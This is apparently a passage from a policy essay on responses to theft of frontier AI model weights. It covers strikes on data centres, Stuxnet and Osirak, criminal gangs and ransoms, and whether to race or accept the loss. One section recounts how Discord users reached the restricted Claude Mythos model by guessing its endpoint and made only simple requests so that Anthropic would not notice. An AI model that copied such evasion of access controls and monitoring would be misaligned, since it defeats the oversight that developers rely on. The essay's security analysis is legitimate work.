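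China would certainly feel the loss of such a site. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Cottier and Bye estimate that by August it had also received about 11 per cent of the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold.

But Chinese companies have plenty of compute elsewhere. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 1,000 data centres in China, most of them presumably much smaller. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, equal to about a million H100 chips this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. That is about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

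A victim state could hardly bomb chips that the thief rents, because they are in countries it is not in conflict with and often belong to companies based in the victim state or its allies. It would not need to, because the cloud company can close the thief's account.

Satellite images can show where a big data centre is and roughly how powerful it is, but not which model it runs. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many kinds of customer. Even a site that belongs to a single developer may be the wrong target. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users' questions, with no current plans to train models there. If a thief had a site like that, destroying it would interrupt a commercial service but do little to delay the thief's next model.

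### How long rebuilding takes

Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under a year. According to Epoch AI, a building at Horinger has taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. A thief in China might therefore need one to two years to build a replacement for a destroyed site.

The thief could recover sooner by putting chips into existing buildings. China has a lot of empty data centre space, though much of it dates from before the AI boom and may not supply enough power for AI chips. Chips are scarcer, because of export controls and Huawei's limited production, so an attack that destroyed them would hurt a Chinese thief for longer than one that only damaged buildings or power lines. A thief that could buy freely from Nvidia would recover faster.

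### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

A state can try to slow a rival through secret sabotage. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. The plant's centrifuges spin at very high speed, and Stuxnet interfered with the equipment that controls such speeds (Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*).

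In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and the three analysts thought Stuxnet could be the cause.

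In a second analysis in February 2011, they said Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, so it lost roughly one in nine. Dawn reported that they called the effect significant because the attack delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacements. But according to the Iran Times, they found that the attack had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's uranium enrichment vary widely. The *New York Times* reported in June 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who reviewed inspection data in 2013, considered the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought that Stuxnet might have helped Iran on balance. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued the same year that, despite its complexity, the operation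 had slowed enrichment only temporarily. The low estimates seem more convincing because enrichment continued throughout, but nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded it without the attack.

AI chips resemble Iran's centrifuges in two ways that help a saboteur. Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, the Iran Times reported, so each loss mattered more than it would have with unlimited supplies. A thief cut off from the best chips would have the same problem. Large training runs also break down often for ordinary reasons, so a thief might take some time to recognise sabotage. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips.

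Stuxnet stayed secret until 2010, when security researchers found it on computers far from Natanz. Iran then took steps that probably limited further damage, and its opponents had to keep attacking. An explosion and fire at Natanz in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and another explosion cut the power in April 2021, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). Within days of the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet.

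### Osirak and the hidden programme

Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear programme openly on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had started it up. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and many people call the raid a success for that reason alone. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, thanked the Israeli commander for making that year's Gulf War easier.

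Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the programme using Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and that the raid prompted its leaders to start one. She also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the staff had grown from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Former colleagues have questioned his reliability, so these figures may be too high. But after the 1991 war, UN inspectors found a large secret programme, much of which foreign intelligence services had missed.

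The raid may therefore have delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to get one. A thief whose data centre was bombed could react similarly, by spreading its chips over smaller sites that are harder to find. The thief could not easily hide a site as large as Horinger, so its training would probably suffer. The hacking unit's few hundred chips would be much easier to hide.

The more recent attacks on Iran did far more damage than Stuxnet. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Albright and Faragasso concluded in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the attacks had set the nuclear programme back significantly. Yet the Institute for Science and International Security warned that stocks of enriched uranium and some uninstalled centrifuges had survived and could still be used for weapons. Stolen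 weights are even more likely than uranium to survive an attack.

### The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026 there was little evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. On 1 March that year, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed drones. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

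AWS confirmed that the strikes damaged its buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments, which shows how quickly an attack on a shared data centre affects ordinary people.

AWS designs its zones so that a customer can lose one and continue in another. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones, which was more than that design could withstand. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that a second zone there failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 and gave no date for reopening.

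Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. In July they also claimed to have destroyed the company's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim was unconfirmed when TechSpot published *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), and Amazon's cloud region there was already offline.

The strikes are useful evidence of how long repairs take, although they had nothing to do with stolen models. Some sites remained out of action for more than six months, longer than the lead a thief might gain by stealing a frontier model. AWS's repairs may have been unusually slow, because the fighting resumed in July and made rebuilding dangerous.

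However, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most of the customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A thief with backups of its weights might have more trouble finding spare chips than those customers did, because few organisations have as many data centres in as many countries as Amazon does.

In Iran too, an Israeli-US strike on 6 April damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports the country's AI platform, according to state media quoted in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The strike also hit laboratories and a mosque. Israel said it was attacking alleged military infrastructure in Iranian academic institutions. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) reported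 that the strike outraged Iranians across the political spectrum, presumably including many who disliked their government.

Data centre owners may now build with attacks in mind. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A state that expected reprisals for stealing a model could move its own data centres underground before the theft.

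### The reply to theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the United States responding to a model theft with sabotage. China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model made by the fictional American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese developer that receives the model.

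The attacks do no serious immediate damage. China has already gathered 40 per cent of its AI compute in one protected zone, cut off from outside networks and divided so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

In the scenario AI 2027, DeepCent is running and improving the stolen model by August, but it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. The chip shortage has slowed it far more than sabotage has. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

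The authors chose these outcomes, so the story is not evidence that sabotage would fail. But the thief's dilemma in the story is real. Gathering chips in one isolated zone makes them easier to defend against hackers but also easier to bomb. Spreading them out makes bombing less effective, but leaves more sites to guard against hackers and makes training harder.

### Punishing a theft or preventing an advantage

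A state could attack a data centre to punish the theft or to stop the thief from gaining an advantage later. A punitive attack could hit any site the thief values, whether or not the stolen model runs there, but a preventive attack has to hit the compute that the thief needs for its next step, and enough of it to matter.

The best-known arguments for attacking data centres are about prevention. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban on large training runs. Neither proposal depends on a theft, and Yudkowsky's would apply equally to a company that had developed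 its model honestly.

Others doubt that preventive attacks work. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI would probably fail, partly because governments cannot see a rival's progress clearly. Dan Reiter, a political scientist, concluded in 2005 that the Osirak raid had done little to delay Iraq's nuclear programme and may have made Saddam Hussein more determined. Braut-Hegghammer's findings also suggest that the raid made Saddam more determined, though she gives it more credit than Reiter does for forcing Iraq onto a slower route to a bomb.

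Few, if any, analysts defend bombing a data centre purely as punishment for theft, and the case for it is poor. Self-defence does not cover a theft that is already over. The bombing could kill people who had no part in the theft and would leave the thief with its copy. It would also invite attacks on the victim's own data centres. The United States would have the most to lose from that exchange, since Colossus 2 alone has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. In April 2026 Iran threatened to destroy a $30 billion American-backed AI data centre planned in Abu Dhabi.

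Covert sabotage is easier to justify when it has a narrow preventive purpose, such as disabling a hacking unit's cluster for a few weeks so that the hospitals the unit was about to attack could fix their software. The saboteur would have to know which cluster the unit was using and be able to disable it without disabling anyone else's.

Slowing the thief's work on a successor requires a much larger attack, and the attacker has little time. In the five-site example, the thief finishes training the successor after six months if nobody interferes. An attack in the seventh month would be too late, because the thief could already have backed up the successor as well.

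## What changes if the thief is a criminal group or a proxy?

A criminal gang that stole a model would probably have no data centre worth bombing, because it could rent chips or use a hacked cloud account. If a copy needs 16 chips and each rents for about $3 an hour, running it costs about $35,000 a month, which a successful gang could afford. A gang also has no diplomats to expel and no trade to lose. But its members need to collect and spend money, and some live in countries where the police will arrest them.

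| Thief | What it wants | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | To try a new model and impress other enthusiasts | Losing access, or a criminal charge |
| Extortion gangs | A ransom | Arrest, and the loss of servers, money and reputation |
| Insiders who sell | Money, or revenge on an employer | Prison, because they often live in the victim's country |
| Contractors who work for a state | Government contracts | Losing those contracts, or arrest abroad |
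| Gangs that a state tolerates | Ransoms from foreigners | That the state will stop protecting them |

These groups deal with one another. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling its hacking tools to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. Similarly, an engineer who sold a model's weights might deal only with a broker and never learn who ended up with them.

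### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a few enthusiasts got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected companies because the model is good at hacking. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that looks for unreleased models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it.

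One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's and had some access to its systems, but the group still had to guess the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the group's knowledge of those names to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ had allegedly stolen about four terabytes of data from Mercor. TeamPCP, which later offered Mistral's code for sale, had already compromised the free software tool that Lapsus$ used to get in. The amateurs therefore benefited from the work of two criminal groups.

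A member said the group was "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026). The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

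Nobody reported any theft of weights, so closing the group's access would end the misuse.

David Lindner, a security executive, argued that if a random online forum could get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, China already had. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him but reports no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. His worry is still reasonable. The public learned of the amateurs' access because one of them talked to a reporter, and a spy who had used the same route would have kept quiet.

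If the amateurs had copied the weights, their harmless motives would have mattered little, because any of them could have shared the file. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, an early Meta model, on the forum 4chan about a week after its release. Meta had sent the weights to approved researchers, so nobody had to break in. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

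### Hacking for hire at i-Soon

In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security. It allegedly billed them $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its targets included the US Defense Intelligence Agency, a research university and four Asian foreign ministries.

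Prosecutors allege that the ministries ordered some of these intrusions. In other cases i-Soon chose the target itself and tried to sell the data to different bureaus. A victim would find it hard to tell which kind of intrusion it had suffered, because the same company carried out both. Yet under the stricter legal test for proxies, China might be responsible only for the intrusions its ministries ordered.

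A company like i-Soon that stole a model without orders would have dozens of possible buyers and could sell the same file to several of them. To delete the stolen copies, the victim would then have to break into each buyer's network as well as the contractor's. Before the first sale, though, the contractor might hold the only stolen copies, and its network is probably easier to break into than a ministry's.

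Insurance Journal's *US Indicts Slew of Alleged Chinese Hackers, Sanctions Company Over Spy Campaign* (2025) reports that the United States also sanctioned a Chinese technology company and offered a $10 million reward. All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, so no court had tested the allegations. Sanctions would probably do little to hurt i-Soon, because its main customers were Chinese government agencies that had no reason to drop it over US objections.

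### What the police did to LockBit

The best evidence of what police can do to a gang comes from LockBit. The gang rented out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its customers, called affiliates, broke into companies and copied their data before locking the originals. SecurityWeek reports that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) counted more than 7,000 LockBit attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and believes the gang extorted over $1 billion.

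In February 2024 police from ten countries acted together against the LockBit gang. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* describes how the agency got inside LockBit's network and took control of the system its affiliates used to run attacks. The agency also took over the website where the gang published stolen data, and used it to expose the gang's secrets. Police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They also took down 34 servers in eight countries, according to Eurojust (2024), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. The National Crime Agency obtained over 1,000 keys that could unlock victims' files.

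The operation badly damaged LockBit at first. By May, the group's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent and its number of affiliates from 194 to 69, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Britain, the United States and Australia also imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they identified as its leader.

LockBit tried to come back, launching a new version of its software in September 2025 and asking new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. The table draws mainly on Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), which counts the victims that gangs list on their websites.

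| Period | Victims LockBit listed | Victims all gangs listed | LockBit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | – | – | 20–30% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 79 | 2,416 | 3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 163 | 2,122 | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Too few for the top ten | 2,830 | About 3% at most |

The last share is an upper limit calculated from the totals for the ten largest gangs. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one explanation for the relapse, that affiliates who had moved to rival gangs chose not to return.

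The police thus broke the largest gang, but other gangs more than replaced it. Gangs listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024, when the police struck, and nearly three times as many in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks may have grown less than the lists suggest, because gangs mostly list victims who have not paid, and fewer victims now pay. The lists are also unreliable, since LockBit padded its own with old cases. Still, 117 gangs claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, so an affiliate whose gang collapses can join many others.

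If a gang stole a model, such an affiliate could take the weights with them. Police might capture every copy if they seized both the gang's servers and the affiliate's computers early enough. A late seizure would achieve little, like Australia's operation against the host of the Medibank data, which came after the files had been online for two years.

Police pressure may also push gangs towards victims in other countries. Americans used to make up more than half of LockBit's victims, but in early 2026 they made up about a fifth. Check Point Research thinks the gang may be avoiding countries that pursue it hard, although it may have recruited affiliates from other places. If gangs do avoid such countries, a vigorous American response to model theft could make Mistral a more attractive target than OpenAI.

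### A ransom for the weights

Extortion gangs often threaten to publish what they have stolen. If a gang published a frontier model's weights, any government or other gang could download them. Those most at risk might be hospitals and banks with no connection to the developer, so the government has a stake in whether the developer pays the ransom.

A company that pays a gang to delete stolen data cannot check whether the gang has done so, whereas one that pays to unlock its files can test the key. The gang LockBit kept the data of victims who had paid. Coveware, which advises victims of extortion, describes a more recent case in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, and it then emerged that a different criminal group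 had samples of it.

Victims seem to have learned from such cases. About a quarter of the organisations hit in a 2021 data-theft campaign by the Cl0p gang paid, according to Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that less than 2.5 per cent paid in a later campaign that exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit, and almost nobody did in the two after that. In the theft-only cases Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026, 15 per cent of victims paid, also an unusually low share.

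The case for paying is better for weights than for medical records, because a model loses much of its value within months. Even if a gang takes the money and publishes the weights six months later, the developer has gained time in which software companies can fix many of the flaws the model could have found. A large gang also has some reason to keep its word, since future victims will not pay a gang known for cheating. However, Check Point Research makes this point about gangs that promise keys to unlock files, and a broken promise to delete a file is much harder to detect. The point also applies less to new gangs, and 42 of the 117 gangs active in the third quarter of 2026 had never claimed a victim before.

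A gang that understood what it had stolen would ask for far more than the average ransom. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) puts the average payment that quarter at just over $1 million. That is a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to train, so a ransom near the average might also look cheap.

However, the gang could take the ransom and quietly sell the model to an intelligence service, which would have no reason to publish it. The developer would believe that paying had worked. Payment can also be illegal. American law generally forbids paying someone under blocking sanctions, such as Khoroshev, and a developer often cannot tell who will receive the money.

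The strongest objection to paying a ransom is that it encourages other gangs. Suppose that publication would cost a developer $500 million, and that paying a $20 million ransom cuts the chance of publication from 90 to 60 per cent. The payment reduces the developer's expected loss from publication by $150 million, so the developer has good reason to pay. But if news of the payment leads to another theft, a second developer in the same position would still expect to lose $300 million from publication even after paying. A government has reason to count that second loss when deciding whether to allow the first payment, although the first developer does not.

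These figures are invented. A government that expected publication to put lives at risk might reasonably agree to a payment to delay it, but refusing to pay seems right as a general rule. A developer can still negotiate without intending to pay, which may delay publication and give the police time to look for the copies.

### Pressing the state that shelters the gang

Police can do little about a gang when the country it works from refuses to arrest the members. The United States faced this problem in May 2021, when DarkSide, a gang that US officials believed worked from Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down a pipeline that delivers nearly half of the east coast's transport fuel, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of it a month later.

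President Biden said the Russian government had "some responsibility to deal with this", though he did not accuse it of ordering the attack. At a summit in Geneva in June, he gave President Putin a list of critical infrastructure that Russia's hackers must not attack. The Conversation's *How the Biden administration is making gains in an uphill battle* explains that an attack on anything on the list would merit an American response. MSSP Alert reported that the two leaders also set up a group of experts through which the United States passed on information about the gangs.

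On 14 January 2022, seven months after the summit, Russia's FSB announced the arrest of members of REvil, a gang with links to DarkSide. The Russian state news agency TASS reported 14 arrests, according to The Record's *White House*. Russian authorities also seized 426 million roubles, then worth about $5.5 million, and 20 luxury cars, according to Security Affairs' *One of the REvil members arrested by FSB was behind Colonial Pipeline*. An American official said one of the men had carried out the Colonial attack.

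The pressure had worked, but only to a limited extent. Russia charged the men with a payments offence. It was massing troops near Ukraine at the time and may have made the arrests to gain goodwill or to show Washington what it would lose in a quarrel. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended. Russian courts eventually convicted at least eight of the men. Four went free in 2025 because they had already served their sentences in custody.

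A host state would have less reason to help after a model theft, because it might want the model for itself. Russia had no use for a shut-down American pipeline, but its intelligence services could use a model of Mythos's class. If Washington told the FSB which servers held the stolen weights and asked it to seize them, it might well do so and keep a copy. It would be safer for the victim to ask for the gang's arrest without saying what the gang had stolen, and to identify the servers only to a government it trusts with the model.

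## When is it better to accept the theft and rebuild the lead?

A victim state may conclude that any reprisal would do more harm than good. It can then choose restraint, which means securing its remaining models and continuing research at the usual pace. Or it can race, spending more money and taking more risks to build better models before the thief makes full use of the stolen one. Racing leaves the developer's staff less time to find out how the thief got in.

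### How fast a stolen model loses its value

Both policies rely on a stolen model going out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one index of general ability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a stolen copy of today's best model would be about 7 points behind the new best model in six months if the thief ran it without improving it. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released six months later.

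How long a stolen model stays useful depends on how good the thief's own models are. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored about 157, when the best score was about 162. If Moonshot's models also improve by 14 points a year, they would reach 162 in a little over four months. After that, a thief at Moonshot's level that had only run the stolen model would have a better one of its own. A state without a good developer would benefit for longer.

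The result changes if the thief uses the copy to speed up its own research. The table assumes that the victim keeps improving by 14 points a year and that the thief starts level with it on the day of the theft.

| What the thief does with the copy | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs it | 7 points behind | 14 points behind |
| Improves it at half the victim's pace | 3.5 points behind | 7 points behind |
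| Improves it at the victim's pace | Level | Level |
| Improves it 20% faster than the victim | 1.4 points ahead | 2.8 points ahead |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. The nearest evidence comes from distillation, where a company trains its model on another model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI say that it gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but they do not say how much shorter. Stolen weights should help more than answers do, since the thief can run as many copies as its chips allow and nobody can cut off its access. But a company that has kept up by learning from a leader's models has nobody to learn from once it catches up. I don't expect many thieves to reach the bottom row unless they have more compute than the victim.

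Racing is a hard way to rebuild a lead. A victim that worked 10 per cent faster would gain an extra 0.7 points in six months. To rebuild a five-point lead within a year over a thief that kept up its old pace, it would have to improve by 19 points instead of 14, which is more than a third faster.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K3 and Fable 5 barely overlap, so the real gap in July could have been much smaller than five points. Progress could also slow. Models that did not reason step by step before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a stolen copy that nobody improved would trail by 3 points after six months.

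The index also measures general ability, which matters most to a commercial or military rival. But if the stolen model can find a flaw in a hospital's unpatched software, it remains just as dangerous to the hospital after better models come out, until someone fixes the software.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

The best-known case of a state racing to rebuild its lead after a theft began at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked there from 1944 to 1946 as a member of the British team. He gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions and explained how it worked. He also passed on American production rates for plutonium and enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union could use to estimate how many bombs the United States had.

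The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. By its own account, the CIA was still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date five days earlier. Espionage accounts for only part of that error. The Nuclear Museum estimates that Soviet atomic spying altogether saved between six months and two years. Fuchs thought his information had saved at least one year.

Historians find it hard to measure how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme, because the supply of uranium largely set its pace. The head of the programme also distrusted his spies and used their reports mainly to check his own scientists' work. A thief who steals a finished AI model skips much more of the work, because the weights are the product itself. But access to compute could limit the thief, as the supply of uranium limited the Soviet Union.

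Britain sent Fuchs to prison. It was the United States that sped up its weapons programme.

### Why Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, which scientists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Fuchs had confessed to a British interrogator a week earlier, but his confession may not have prompted Truman's decision.

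The dates suggest that Fuchs's spying did not prompt Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein found in *In Any Light* (1989) that Truman learned about Fuchs the day after announcing the decision. Herbert York, a physicist who wrote a history of the decision, claimed that three of Truman's advisers already knew on 31 January 1950, the day of the announcement. Galison and Bernstein reject this because they found no document from the time to support it and a good deal of evidence against it.

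The Soviet test had started the debate months before. After Truman announced the test in September, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, wrote to his colleagues about the hydrogen bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) told the president in November that he believed this memorandum had prompted the discussion. Truman also ordered a review of American strategy on 31 January. The directive, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, gives the Soviet Union's probable atomic bomb and possible hydrogen bomb as the reason.

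An article from Oxford University Press also offers a less flattering explanation. It argues that Truman gave little thought to strategy or the technical problems, and needed to look tough after a run of bad press. Galison and Bernstein's account partly supports this. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting, and they list public and congressional opinion among his concerns. But much of that pressure came from the Soviet test, so the political explanation is largely compatible with the strategic one. Espionage influenced the January decision at most indirectly, by bringing the test forward.

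The Fuchs case had a more direct influence on what Truman did next. The January decision had left open how much to spend and how fast to go. On 10 March he secretly agreed to prepare for production before anyone had shown that the hydrogen bomb would work. Galison and Bernstein say that Truman agreed partly because he feared what Fuchs had given away, and partly because of a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, also conclude that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" the March order.

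That fear was mostly mistaken. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946, but the design he heard about there did not work. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in 1952 that Soviet scientists who followed it would have failed just as the Americans did. Robert Oppenheimer had made much the same point in February 1950, before the March order. The United States therefore accelerated its hydrogen bomb program partly because of a theft that had given the Soviet Union almost nothing useful.

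### What the hurry cost

Los Alamos put most of its staff on a six-day week in March 1950. It also planned to replace some of its usual model testing and theoretical calculation with full-scale explosions, which could save time but were more likely to fail. Within months, new calculations showed that the design was hopeless. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that someone could have done those calculations earlier, because the data were already available.

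The project also took resources from weapons that worked. The hydrogen bomb needed tritium, which came from the same reactors as plutonium, and the commission's chairman told Congress in November 1950 that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones. The commission's scientific advisers complained that the project was interfering with work on ordinary bombs, which were improving quickly.

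The United States still tested a hydrogen bomb first, in November 1952, about three years before the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design. It is doubtful how much the crash programme contributed to that lead, since Bethe attributed the successful design to a series of accidents. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the 1952 test may even have revealed the design, because Soviet scientists could have worked it out from the fallout. Later Soviet accounts describe an independent discovery, so I would not rely on that claim. But Oppenheimer and another senior adviser, Vannevar Bush, had foreseen the risk and wanted to delay the test.

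An AI developer in a hurry would face similar temptations. It could shorten the tests that show whether a new model will help someone build a weapon or behave deceptively, which would make the next model more dangerous. It could also postpone security work that slows researchers down, such as limiting who can reach the weights, which would make the next model easier to steal. There is no public case of a developer racing after a weight theft, so how far one would go is a guess. But if developers are already working about as fast as they safely can, much of any extra speed has to come from cuts like these, unless they get more chips, which would let them run more experiments without cutting tests.

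### The case for restraint

The victim's own spying is one reason for restraint. American officials regarded the 2015 theft of the government's personnel records as legitimate espionage. Punishing the theft of a model would set a standard that other states could apply to American agencies.

Another reason to accept the theft is that punishment does not bring the secret back. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because governments punish theft even though a prison sentence does not recover the money. It is more persuasive for AI than for most secrets, because the thief's gain may shrink within months even if nobody responds.

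In practice, the strongest reason to accept a theft seems to be that the victim wants other things from the thief. For example, the Trump administration's decision not to put DeepSeek on an export blacklist, reported in June 2026, was meant to protect a trade truce. Whether that is wise depends on how much the thief gains. If a stolen model gives China four months' advantage in commercial products, a long interruption in rare earth supplies could easily cost the United States more than the theft. Accepting the theft would look much worse if the model could help shut down power stations.

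### The case against it

A thief that suffers no penalty has a strong incentive to steal again. Suppose it steals the victim's best model every six months and runs the copies without doing any research of its own. It would trail by 0 to 7 points, or 3.5 on average, which is closer to the frontier than Moonshot was in July after years of work. Restraint therefore makes sense only if the victim can make the second theft much harder than the first.

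Racing suffers more from the same weakness. The faster the victim improves its models, the more each new one is worth stealing, and a thief that still has access to the network benefits from the victim's extra spending.

Security measures can also do harm. Before Fuchs confessed, the United States and Britain had been planning to work together more closely on atomic energy. His exposure ended those plans, and it took until the mid-1950s to repair the relationship. An AI developer that stopped sharing its models with foreign partners after a theft might similarly lose customers and help.

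### How soon the victim can improve its security

The choice depends above all on how long it takes to secure the next model. Suppose the victim expects to regain a five-point lead, and a second theft would permanently erase it. Each month that the victim pauses research to improve security reduces its lead by about 1.2 points. A one-month pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of another theft by more than about 23 percentage points, say from 60 to 35 per cent. A two-month pause would have to cut it by about 47 percentage points. A pause of more than about four months would lose more points than it could protect.

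This counts only the lead and assumes all research stops. A developer could probably do better by moving its most valuable work to a clean network and continuing there. It can replace stolen passwords within days and reduce the number of people with access to the weights within weeks, but keeping out the most capable intelligence services may take years, if it is possible at all.

Restraint is the better policy when the developer can fix the security flaw within weeks and the thief is likely to do little more than run the copy, either because it lacks compute or because it wanted the model for a particular job. The case for restraint is stronger if the victim has a lot to lose from a quarrel. The developer must first be sure that the intruder has gone, which can take time.

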